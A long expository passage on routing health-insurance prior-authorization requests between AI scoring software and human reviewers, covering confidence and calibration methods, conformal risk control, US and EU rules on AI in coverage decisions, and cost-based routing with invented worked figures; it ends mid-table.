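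In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 94 quiz cases 20 times each. They also tried a combined score, which multiplies the share of runs that gave a particular answer by the average confidence stated for that answer. The table gives the AUC for each method.

| Model | Stated confidence, first answer | Agreement among 20 answers | Combined score |
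|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

For Gemini, agreement was far better than the first stated confidence, which was barely better than a coin toss. For the other three models, the differences are small enough to be due to chance, since there were only 94 cases.

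Running the model repeatedly doesn't reveal a mistake it makes every time. Qiu and colleagues also studied 181 patients with liver cancer. In the half of cases with the highest evidence scores, the model was right 98.9% of the time with complete records and 84.6% without the imaging. Several of the wrong diagnoses made without imaging stayed the same across five runs. Likewise, a model that takes "completed physical therapy without relief" as proof of six weeks' treatment will probably do so in all five runs.

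### Comparing different models

A second model from another developer might make different mistakes. Suppose it also gets 80 of the insurer's 1,000 requests wrong. If its errors were independent of the first model's, both would be wrong on six or seven requests. If it repeated half of the first model's errors, both would be wrong on 40. Two models that both misjudge a criterion always give the same answer, because a criterion is either met or not met.

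The evidence suggests that different models' errors overlap a lot. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared confident errors, though it compared them on only 46 science questions. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models overlapped more.

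The reliability of agreement between models also depends on which answer they agree on. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested five pairs of models on patients' messages. When both models in a pair chose self-care, they were usually right, but their agreement that a clinician should urgently review a message was unreliable. Because models can share errors, *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) gives a sensible rule that disagreement can queue a case for review but agreement can't close it.

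### Cases unlike those in testing

The distance check described earlier for chest X-rays can help spot unfamiliar cases, as can measuring how much the answer changes across slightly different versions of the same network. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared methods of this kind with systems trained to give an extra answer, "pass to an expert". They used about 101,000 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma.

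One of the trained systems learned a bad shortcut and deferred mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added noise to the images, it deferred many that it would have got right, while the best of the variation methods still deferred the ones it would have got wrong. None of the models classified glaucoma acceptably on photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, so the researchers didn't compare deferral on those photographs. If a large clinic switches to a new record system, the insurer should probably have people review the clinic's requests until it has tested the AI on the new files.

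### Error rates on similar cases

An insurer whose nurses already review requests can also check how often the nurses overturn the system's decisions on similar requests. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb turned this idea into a method called evidence-calibrated selection. Cancer researchers need to know how many lines of therapy a patient has had, but a change of drugs doesn't always start a new line. GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decided whether each change started a new line.

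The system got 56 of 780 changes wrong, and the errors were concentrated in certain types of change. Changes involving a transplant made up 8.7% of the total but 34% of the errors. Switches to a different class of drug were far more common, at 62.6% of the total, but accounted for only 5.4% of the errors. The type of change is therefore a good predictor of whether the system is wrong.

Evidence-calibrated selection uses that clue as follows:

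1. It groups the changes by type, such as drugs added, removed or repeated.
2. It sets a starting estimate of the error, called the prior, from clinicians' past decisions. If they counted about 90% of such changes as new lines, the prior is 0.10 for a call of "new line" and 0.90 for a call of "same line".
3. It updates the prior with the number of similar calls that clinicians have reviewed and overturned.
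4. It multiplies the chances that each of a patient's calls is right, as if they were independent, to get one confidence score for the patient.
5. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest scores, and their decisions feed into the next round.

The formula for the third step is

estimated error = (overturned calls + k × prior) / (reviewed calls + k).

Oni and colleagues set k at 4, so the prior counts as much as four reviewed calls. Suppose the invented insurer's nurses have reviewed 20 requests in which the system accepted home exercise as treatment, and overturned one of those calls. With a prior of 0.10, the estimate is (1 + 4 × 0.10) / (20 + 4), or 5.8%. The prior matters more when there are few reviews. After two reviews and no overturned calls, the estimate is 6.7%, which is more believable than the observed rate of zero. After 200 reviews and ten overturned calls, it is 5.1%, close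 to the observed 5%.

To test the method, Oni and colleagues simulated reviews of 100 groups of 100 patients, drawn from the 136. They measured how many patients clinicians had to review before the residual error fell to 5%.

| Patients reviewed first | Share reviewed to reach 5% residual error |
|---|---|
| Those with a wrong call (a perfect selector) | 29.8% |
| Lowest evidence-calibrated confidence | 44.6% |
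| Lowest confidence stated by the model | 62.2% |
| Random order | 81.9% |

Residual error here means the share of all patients who are unreviewed and have at least one wrong call. If clinicians review 44.6 of every 100 patients and the residual error is 5%, then five of the 55.4 unreviewed patients have a wrong call, which is an error rate of about 9% in that group. An insurer that wanted at most 5% errors among unreviewed requests would have to review more.

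In practice, nobody can observe the true residual error, so the decision to stop reviewing has to rely on an estimate. The method's estimate reached 5% only after clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of patients, when the true figure was 2.1%. That is still much better than relying on the model's stated confidence, which required reviewing 84% of patients before the estimate fell to 5%. The method may overestimate the error because it learns mostly from the patients it picked as doubtful. For the same reason, an insurer would also need to check some randomly chosen requests that the method rates as safe.

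The simulation used one disease, one inexpensive model and clinicians' decisions as the truth. Past cases also become less useful when conditions change. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, tested whether decisions get more accurate as the confidence threshold rises. Confidence based on the number of past observations worked well when the main problem was too little data. On film ratings from a later period, it failed as often as random selection. Disagreement among models and the recency of the data worked better, but didn't fully solve the problem. If the insurer rewrites its home-exercise rule, 200 reviews under the old rule could make the system look safer than it is.

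### Setting a limit on errors

None of these scores comes with a threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to set one that keeps the expected error under a chosen limit, even if the score is badly calibrated.

Suppose the insurer wants wrong approvals by the system to stay at or below 1% of all requests. It takes 999 labelled requests and tries different thresholds. For each threshold it counts the requests that the system would have approved wrongly, adds one, and divides by 1,000. The extra one allows for the possibility that the next request is an error. The insurer then uses the lowest threshold that keeps the result within the limit. These figures are invented:

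| Threshold | Approved by the system | Wrong approvals | (Wrong approvals + 1) / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 700 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.98 | 450 | 3 | 0.4% |

The insurer would choose a threshold of 0.95. If no threshold passes, it sends every request to human reviewers. With a limit of 1%, it needs at least 99 labelled requests. With fewer, the one extra error added in the calculation would put the result over the limit even if the system made no errors.

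The guarantee depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the labelled requests and the new one are exchangeable, meaning the new request could equally well have been any of those in the labelled set. The second is that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any request. Wrong approvals as a share of all requests satisfy the second assumption, since a stricter threshold can only remove approvals. But the error rate among approved requests (9 out of 600, or 1.5%, in the example) can rise if the stricter threshold removes mostly correct approvals. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to losses that can rise in this way, provided the procedure is stable enough.

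Even when the assumptions hold, the limit applies to the average over many sets of labelled cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that the system missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit.

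An insurer that has only one set of labelled cases may want a stricter test. Qiu and colleagues fix the share of cases to accept in advance, for example the top half of 300 labelled cases, and allow automation only if a cautious lower estimate of accuracy meets the target. Of the 150 accepted cases, up to three can be wrong if the target is 95%, and none if it is 98%.

An overall limit can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If 5% of the insurer's requests are for children, a 1% limit on all requests would still allow the system to approve 20% of the children's requests wrongly. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a failure in data on 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. The system predicted death, survival or both, and cleared patients without review if it predicted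 only survival. Its predictions included the true outcome for 91.0% of patients, just above the 90% target, but it cleared 39.0% of those who died. Most patients survived, so survivors largely determined the threshold.

Using a separate threshold for each outcome cut that figure to 1.7%, but the system then sent 95.6% of all patients to review because there were too few deaths to support a less cautious threshold. A separate threshold with a 90% target needs at least nine deaths among the labelled cases, and the sets of 31 patients used to choose the thresholds contained about seven on average. The study was small and retrospective, but an insurer would have the same difficulty with any rare kind of request.

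Some error limits cannot be met without a lot of human review. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a system's overall error rate μ is higher than α, the limit set for the answers it keeps, it must hand over at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of its cases. With an error rate of 8% and a limit of 2%, the minimum is 6.1%, which is enough only if the score picks out the errors perfectly.

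When Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another whose error rate was above the limit, the system exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 tests. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't fix those failures, though it helped when conditions changed gradually. After a change, the insurer therefore has to label new cases and choose the threshold again, and sometimes no threshold will pass. When Qiu and colleagues added more patients with a rarer liver cancer, accuracy in the top half fell to 88.3%. When they ran their test on labelled cases from the new mix, it almost always turned automatic acceptance off.

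## Fixing what each route may decide

A threshold of 0.95 identifies the requests that the hypothetical insurer's system will probably get right, but it doesn't determine whether the system is allowed to decide them. Even if the system correctly found, with 99.9% confidence, that a patient didn't meet the criteria for an MRI scan, California law would still forbid it to deny the scan. The insurer therefore has to write down what each route may decide before it picks a threshold, and the software has to apply those rules before it uses the score.

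### Why the rules come first

Another reason for this order, besides the law, is that a high score means little just after a policy changes, as with the rewritten home-exercise rule.

A threshold is also easy to change. An insurer with a long backlog will be tempted to lower its threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 for a week. In the invented test data used earlier, that raises wrong approvals from 9 to 20. A written rule that the system never approves spinal surgery is harder to weaken, because somebody has to sign the change.

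Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the software vendor CureIS, recommends that health plans document each tool's intended use, populations and ways of failing, and define when it may act and when it must defer. At the invented insurer, the software then works through each request as follows:

1. It looks up the patient's plan and state, which determine who may refuse the request and how soon the answer is due.
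2. It looks for any condition that requires a person regardless of the score.
3. It confirms that the record has evidence for the criteria and that every technical check ran.
4. It compares the score with the threshold.

A request goes straight through only if nothing in the first three steps stops it and the score is high enough.

### The table of authority

These are the invented insurer's rules. State law changes some of them, as described below.

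| Route | Approve | Refuse on medical grounds | Ask for information | Pass the case on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through processing | Yes, but only the whole request | No | No | Yes, to any other route |
| Standard review | No | No | Administrative details only | Yes, back for sorting |
| Clinical review | Yes, but only the whole request | No | Yes | Yes, to a specialist or a hold |
| Specialist escalation | Yes, in full or in part | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a hold or another specialist |
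| Hold | No | No | The named item only | Yes, when the item arrives or the deadline passes |

The words "only the whole request" prevent the software from refusing part of a request while approving the rest. Suppose a doctor asks for 12 sessions of physiotherapy and the software approves eight. The insurer has refused four sessions, even if the letter looks like an approval, so a specialist has to make that decision.

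Standard review staff can still refuse a request for a purely administrative reason, such as a membership that ended last month. KFF notes that state laws on AI mostly cover decisions about medical necessity and may not cover administrative ones, which gives an insurer a reason to classify medical refusals as administrative. "No record of six weeks' treatment" applies a clinical criterion even though it sounds like a paperwork problem, so the invented insurer treats any refusal on that basis as medical.

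### When a high score isn't enough

Some conditions take a case out of straight-through processing, or add a person to it, however confident the system is.

| Condition | Why the score can't settle it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent request or sign of danger | The score doesn't measure the harm from waiting or from missing the danger | The system may approve at once if every check passes. A specialist sees any other urgent request, and any sign of danger, the same day |
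| Irreversible harm, as with spinal surgery | Nobody can undo the treatment after a wrong approval | Specialist escalation |
| New or rewritten policy | The past decisions applied different wording | Clinical review |
| Untested population, such as children | The known error rate comes from other patients | Clinical review, or specialist escalation if the nurse lacks the expertise |
| New model version or record system | The earlier tests used different software or files | Clinical review of the affected requests |

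The rule for urgent requests needs the most careful wording. If an urgent request plainly meets every criterion, making it wait for a nurse would harm the patient the rule is supposed to protect. But a patient who can no longer lift her foot needs more than an approved scan, so a physician has to review her file even if the approval has already gone out.

The system shouldn't override a doctor who marks a request as urgent, and in Medicare Advantage it isn't allowed to. Under the regulations, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Requirements Applicable to Certain Integrated Dual Eligible Special Needs Plans*, the plan may judge whether a patient's own request for a fast decision is justified, but it must speed up the decision if a physician indicates that the normal wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery of function.

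The last three conditions should be temporary. The insurer can set a test for lifting each one, such as the accuracy test on accepted cases described earlier. Without such a test, exceptions accumulate until staff start to ignore them or hardly any cases are handled automatically.

### Federal rules

Section 422.566(d) of the Medicare Advantage regulations requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review any full or partial refusal based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. The reviewer needs a current licence, suitable expertise for the service and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria, but doesn't have to share the treating doctor's specialty, so a spine surgeon doesn't always have to review the refusal of a spine MRI. The section doesn't mention AI and doesn't require this review for approvals.

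In a February 2024 memo, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, said Medicare Advantage plans may use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions, according to the AAMC, an association of US medical schools and teaching hospitals. An algorithm would break the rules if it based decisions on a larger dataset instead of the patient's own history, the physician's recommendations or the clinical notes. CMS also told plans to check a tool for bias before using it, Becker's reported in *CMS issues AI guidance for Medicare Advantage plans*.

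The Biden administration proposed going further, with a binding rule against discrimination by plans that use AI. Patil and Graham write in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* that CMS left this rule out of the final regulations in April 2025.

Private plans run much of Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The regulations for these plans require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any refusal but, according to KFF, don't explicitly address AI.

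Since January 2026, most public programmes have had shorter federal deadlines, which CMS (2024) set at 72 hours for urgent requests and seven calendar days for others. These deadlines cover Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), but not plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. A summary by the consulting firm BHM Healthcare Solutions gives the deadlines for those plans.

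| Type of request | Urgent | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and CHIP, except drugs | 72 hours | 7 calendar days |
| Federal marketplace plans | 72 hours | 15 calendar days |
| Medicare Advantage, drugs under Part B (mostly given in clinics) | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Plans under California's SB 1120 | 72 hours | 5 business days |

California's time limits start on the day the plan has the information it reasonably needs, whereas Medicare Advantage limits start when the plan receives the request and can be extended in some circumstances. If a Medicare Advantage plan misses its deadline, the delay legally counts as a refusal, which the patient can appeal. A file left in the hold queue too long can therefore become a refusal without any clinician having decided to refuse it.

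The 2024 rule also requires the affected plans, including marketplace plans, to give a specific reason for each refusal, except refusals of drugs. "Score below 0.95" would be unlikely to qualify, so the routing record can also help supply the reason.

### State laws

Nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights, which cites KFF. Georgia's governor signed another in May. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) summarises the laws passed this year, which make up the last five rows of this table. Arizona's law does not mention AI, but it is in the table because it affects the same decisions.

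| Law | Who must follow it | Main limit | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | State-regulated health plans and health insurers, and their contractors | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | January 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Health care insurers | The medical director must individually review each refusal on grounds of medical necessity | After June 30, 2026 |
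| Washington SB 5395 | Health carriers, benefit managers and public employees' plans | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or limiting care | Signed March 2026 |
| Indiana HB 1271 | Health insurers | AI may not be the sole basis for changing a claim to a lower-paying code | July 2026 |
| Alabama SB 63 | Health insurers | Decisions that use AI must rest on the patient's own history and circumstances | October 2026 |
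| Utah SB 319 | Health insurers | Health professionals must make refusals by independent judgement, and insurers must disclose their use of AI | January 2027 |
| Georgia's law | Health insurers | AI may take part in decisions, but a licensed provider must review and approve any refusal | January 2027 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) is among the strictest rules. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may refuse or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The software must use the patient's own records, not group data alone, and must be open to state inspection. The act covers California's Medicaid plans only as far as any necessary federal approvals allow.

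The word "delay" could cover holds. If the system pauses the MRI request because the therapy dates are missing, a regulator could argue that software has delayed care on medical grounds. The act allows a plan to wait for information it reasonably needs and has requested, so the risk may be small. To be safe, the invented insurer has a licensed clinician confirm every California hold that involves a clinical criterion.

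It's less clear whether software may approve requests in California. Under the act, only a clinician may make "a determination of medical necessity", and the lawyers Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, read that phrase as covering approvals as well as refusals. If they're right, automatic approval is unlawful for these plans whenever the decision depends on medical necessity.

The text gives some reason to doubt that reading. The ban on software lists denial, delay and modification, but not approval. Another clause specifies what information a plan's software must base "its determination" on, which would be odd if software could never make one. An insurer would need legal advice before relying on either argument.

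The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires the medical director to exercise independent judgement and not to rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. An earlier House version of the bill would have prohibited the use of AI to refuse a request on medical grounds. The final law lets software recommend a refusal, but it also stops the director from simply adopting a nurse's or specialist's recommendation. In Arizona, then, the invented insurer's spine specialist can't refuse the MRI alone. (Whether a director with a long queue really exercises judgement is a separate problem.)

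Many people with commercial coverage won't benefit from the law, which the Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes as a safeguard in commercial insurance. Most workers with insurance through their job are in plans that the employer funds itself, and KFF explains that ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, exempts those plans from most state insurance law. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but regulators haven't explained what that means when an insurer uses AI.

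The state laws may change. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome, and in December 2025 it issued an executive order to restrict them. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that the order can't override state laws. An insurer would be unwise to base its routing policy on the hope that these limits will disappear, especially since many insurers voluntarily pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review refusals on clinical grounds.

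### How Europe differs

US state laws mostly restrict refusals, while Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts how decisions are made. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are narrower when the decision uses health data.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if someone else, such as a bank, draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an insurer's score might count as an automated decision if its reviewers nearly always followed it.

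The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and override or stop them. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for healthcare services. These requirements were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

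### Software that can only approve

The invented insurer uses a common design in which software may approve a request but only a clinician may refuse it. The argument for this design is that a wrong approval usually means the insurer pays for a scan the patient didn't need, whereas a wrong refusal may leave the patient without care unless somebody appeals, and, as noted earlier, few people do.

Supporters also argue that doctors are better judges. Julie Willoughby, who sponsored Arizona's law, told Fox News that it ensures "a doctor, not a computer" makes medical decisions. According to the California State Senate, supporters of California's law said that an algorithm doesn't fully understand a patient's history and needs. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the insurer's physician has never met the patient either and works from the same file as the algorithm. But the physician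 can phone the family doctor, notice something the criteria leave out, and answer for the result. California requires refusal notices sent to doctors to include the responsible clinician's name and direct telephone number.

The main objection, raised by Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, is that the software still determines which requests can be refused. She told TechTarget that doctors' offices don't know what triggers the extra scrutiny, so they can either spend time adding clinical detail that may not help or send the usual documents and risk a refusal.

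UnitedHealth Group's finance chief, Wayne DeVeydt, said in July that AI doesn't determine whether care is approved or denied, and Cigna and Aetna have also said they never use AI to deny care. Sutter accepts that these statements are technically true.

The two sides disagree about cases like this invented one. Two clinics each send 100 MRI requests, and all 200 meet the criteria. The first clinic writes tidy notes, so the software approves 80 requests and sends 20 to reviewers. The second clinic writes notes like "gave back exercises", so the software approves 40 and sends 60 to reviewers. If reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of the requests they see, the first clinic's patients get one wrong refusal and the second clinic's get three. The software refuses no one, but the second clinic's patients are three times as likely to be wrongly refused because of how their doctor writes notes.

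Without the software, though, reviewers would see all 200 requests and wrongly refuse five from each clinic. Both groups of patients are better off with it, and this is the insurers' strongest reply. But it depends on reviewers treating the remaining requests as they would without the software. If they come to see "not approved by the system" as a bad sign and wrongly refuse 10% of the second clinic's 60 remaining requests, its patients get six wrong refusals, one more than with no software.

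A high refusal rate among those 60 wouldn't prove this had happened, since they may simply be the harder cases. To find out, the insurer could mix in some requests that the software would have approved, without telling reviewers which they are. Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, refusal and overturn rates for both groups, broken down by service and specialty, which would at least show where to look. State reporting may help less. Washington's insurers must report how many requests they refuse with the aid of AI, but an insurer could argue that the number is zero if the software only sorted the cases.

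### The rule applied to the MRI request

When the file is complete, the approve-only rule works well and the patient gets a fast answer. Sutter's objection is strongest in the home-exercise version. If the software counts the doctor's one line as treatment, it approves the scan and nobody at the insurer looks further. If it doesn't, the request goes to a nurse and perhaps to a physician who can refuse it. The software's interpretation of "treatment" therefore determines whether a refusal is possible, even though a person makes the final decision.

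The insurer can reduce this problem by telling clinics what evidence it accepts. From January 2027, CMS requires the affected plans to offer an electronic connection that lets a doctor's software look up which documents an approval needs. A clinic that knows the insurer wants an exercise plan and a follow-up note can send both with the request.

In the version without dates, nobody has refused anything, but the patient still has to wait. A rule that restricts only refusals doesn't protect her from the wait, but California's limit on delay may help.

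In the version with conflicting notes, the approve-only rule would let the system approve the scan and close the file with the conflict unresolved. The rule prevents only wrongful denials by the system, so the insurer also needs the override for signs of danger.

### When approval does the harm

Automatic approval can also let through care that the patient would be better off without. An unnecessary back MRI wastes money and may reveal a harmless bulging disc that leads to surgery.

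At a threshold of 0.95, the invented insurer's test found nine wrong approvals in 999 requests. At that rate, 10,000 requests a month would produce about 90 wrong approvals. If all 90 were for back scans, the loss would be mostly financial, but if they were for spinal fusions, the insurer would be paying for 90 permanent operations that didn't meet its criteria. This is why the system can't approve surgery.

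Wrong approvals are also harder to notice than wrong refusals. A patient who gets an unnecessary scan has no reason to appeal, so an insurer that learns only from complaints and appeals will hear about wrong refusals and may keep loosening its rules. It has to check a random sample of approvals to find the wrong ones.

This is more pressing because doctors' offices now use AI to write material for prior authorization requests, as KFF notes. If "completed six weeks of physical therapy" reliably gets a scan approved, that phrase may start to appear in letters for patients who never had the therapy. Indiana's new law addresses a related risk by barring providers from using AI to submit claims unless the provider or a billing professional reviews them.

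Some requests already pass between insurer and provider without anyone reading them. Sutter told TechTarget that Ensemble and a national insurer have automated both sides of radiology requests, with answers within an hour and a 92% success rate. That figure presumably measures how often the process works, and doesn't show how many patients needed the scan. The invented insurer could require evidence from a second document, such as the physiotherapist's attendance record, as well as the letter requesting the scan, before approving it automatically. Clinics with honest but sparse records would then wait longer, and more of their requests would go to a nurse.

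## Choosing a route by expected harm and cost

The invented insurer's rules about who may decide a request often allow more than one route. For example, software may approve an ordinary MRI scan, but a nurse or a specialist could review the request first. To choose among the permitted routes, the insurer can estimate the harm from mistakes and the cost of reviewers' time for each one, then compare the totals.

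### Chow's rule

The simplest version of this comparison comes from research on pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a system should decline to classify an item. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the rule as declining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of 0.2, the system should answer only when its answer is at least 80% likely to be correct.

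Suppose the insurer loses $600 whenever it wrongly approves an MRI scan, and review by a nurse who never makes mistakes costs $25 per request. (All the insurer's figures in this section are invented.) Let p be the chance that a request fails the criteria. Automatic approval has an expected loss of p × $600, so under Chow's rule the insurer sends the request to the nurse if p is above 25/600, or about 4.2%.

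The exact value of p affects the decision only near the limit. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when the penalty for declining is 0.2, the decision is the same whether the model's confidence is 88% or 96%.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Chow's rule has one way to decline and treats whatever happens next as a fixed cost. An insurer has several kinds of reviewer, and all of them make mistakes. The expected cost of a route is then

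cost = h + p × m × A + (1 − p) × w × R.

Here h is the handling cost, m is the share of failing requests that the route approves, and A is the loss from each wrong approval. The share of valid requests that the route refuses is w, and the loss from each wrong refusal is R.

This comparison leaves out wrong refusals for now. Automatic approval costs nothing to handle but misses every wrong approval. Review by a nurse costs $25 and misses 20% of wrong approvals, while review by a specialist costs $120 and misses 5%.

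| Route | Cost if a wrong approval loses $600 | Cost if it loses $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through processing | 600p | 6,000p |
| Clinical review | 25 + 120p | 25 + 1,200p |
| Specialist escalation | 120 + 30p | 120 + 300p |

With a loss of $600, automatic approval and the nurse cost the same when 600p = 25 + 120p, or p = 5.2%. Automatic approval is cheapest below that, and the nurse is cheapest above it. The specialist is never cheapest, because even a request that is certain to fail costs $145 with the nurse and $150 with the specialist. With a loss of $6,000, as for a long course of an expensive drug, automatic approval is cheapest below 0.52%, the nurse between 0.52% and 10.6%, and the specialist above 10.6%.

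So one threshold for all services would be a mistake. Approving every request with a p of 5% or less would be about right for scans. But for the drug, a request with a p of 5% has an expected loss of $300 if the system approves it and $85 if a nurse reviews it.

These limits also assume that p is accurate. In the invented calibration table earlier, 12% of the decisions with 95% confidence were wrong. If approvals had the same error rate, an insurer that trusted the score would set p at 5% and approve scans automatically, even though nurse review would be cheaper at the actual rate of 12%.

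Human review can also lead to wrong refusals, when a nurse passes a valid request to a specialist who agrees with her doubts. If 2% of the valid requests that start with a nurse are wrongly refused, at a loss of $1,000 each, counting that loss raises the limit for automatic approval from 5.2% to 9.0% for the scan and from 0.52% to 0.93% for the drug. Counting wrong refusals makes human review look worse because software that can only approve makes none.

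When p is low, review can increase the total number of errors. If p is 1%, automatically approving 100 requests produces an average of one wrong approval. The nurse route produces an average of 0.2 wrong approvals and about two wrong refusals.

The same problem occurs whenever the reviewer is less reliable than the system on the cases the system passes on. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. In the paper's tests, the reviewer had to be correct about 93% of the time. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026), a small model that read clinical trials passed its least confident answers to a larger model that was less accurate on this task. Referral lowered the estimated combined accuracy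 at every rate tested.

An insurer therefore has to measure its reviewers' accuracy on the doubtful requests they will get, because a nurse who is right on 98% of ordinary files may do much worse on doubtful ones.

### Whose losses count

The formula adds up losses that fall on different people. Wrong approvals cost the insurer money, and eventually its members through higher premiums. Wrong refusals burden patients and their doctors, and may save the insurer the price of the scan.

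If the insurer counts only its own money and the refused patient never appeals, a wrong refusal has a "loss" of −$600. Putting that into the formula lowers the limit for automatic approval of scans from 9.0% to 2.8%, so many more requests go to a nurse. The insurer could then refuse more care without telling anyone to, because its formula would count reviewers' wrong refusals as savings.

For this reason, the finance department shouldn't set R alone. It can supply the handling costs and prices, but clinicians and patients' representatives can better judge how a wrong refusal affects someone. The medical director could then sign the figures, and the insurer could record them in the routing policy with a date and reason for each change.

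Some people will object to putting a price on pain. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) offers a way to avoid setting the costs: limit how many cases the system may decline to classify, then find the classifier that best separates the two groups within those limits. Limits are easier to agree on, but they still imply a price. An insurer that has enough nurses to review every request with a p above 2%, and ignores wrong refusals, is acting as if a wrong approval cost about $1,560. It seems better to state that figure and let people argue about it.

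### Testing the figures

Nobody will know these numbers precisely, so the insurer should change them one at a time and see how the limit changes. In this table, the starting limit for automatic approval of a scan is 9.0%.

| Figure changed | Starting value | Limit if halved | Limit if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong approval | $600 | 17.3% | 4.6% |
| Cost of the nurse | $25 | 6.5% | 14.0% |
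| Loss from a wrong refusal | $1,000 | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Share of wrong approvals the nurse misses | 20% | 8.0% | 11.8% |

The loss from a wrong approval has the largest effect, and the nurse's miss rate has the smallest. The practical effect depends on how many requests change route. If only 100 of the month's 10,000 requests have a p between 7.1% and 12.5%, choosing $500 or $2,000 for R would affect about 1% of the work. Errors close to the limit also cost little. At a p of 7%, automatic approval costs $42 and nurse review costs $52, so choosing the nurse by mistake loses $10.

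The insurer should also check for costs it has left out. A request that the nurse can't approve also takes $120 of a specialist's time. Including that cost for the failing requests she catches raises the limit from 5.2% to 6.5% in the version without wrong refusals. The formula also leaves out the cost of waiting for information and assumes there are enough reviewers for all the requests routed to them.

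The relative size of the losses can change both the limit and the order in which people and software should look at a case. Dai and Singh (2024), in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, modelled patients who see either an AI system or a specialist first. The second opinion is pulled towards the first, an effect called anchoring. It was generally better for low-risk patients to see the AI first and for high-risk patients, for whom a missed diagnosis matters most, to see the specialist first. For some patients in between, it was best not to use AI.

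Dai and Singh then applied the model to data on glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. When a missed diagnosis cost the same as unnecessary treatment, putting AI first reduced costs by about 23–45% compared with using it as a second opinion. When a missed diagnosis cost much more and the specialist tended to miss cases, using a highly sensitive AI as the second opinion reduced costs by about 23–46% compared with putting AI first. Because of anchoring, the nurse's 20% miss rate also may not hold if she sees the system's answer before forming her own.

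### Deciding by risk and not by label

An R of $1,000 is an average, and for a few patients a wrong refusal could be fatal. The most likely diagnosis is a poor way to identify them. *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, by the mathematician Jeffrey Humpherys and the physician Makoto Jones, explains why with a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort. An AI system lists five possible causes, each with its own risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days.

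| Cause | Probability | Risk if this is the cause | Contribution to the patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (too little blood reaching the heart) | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
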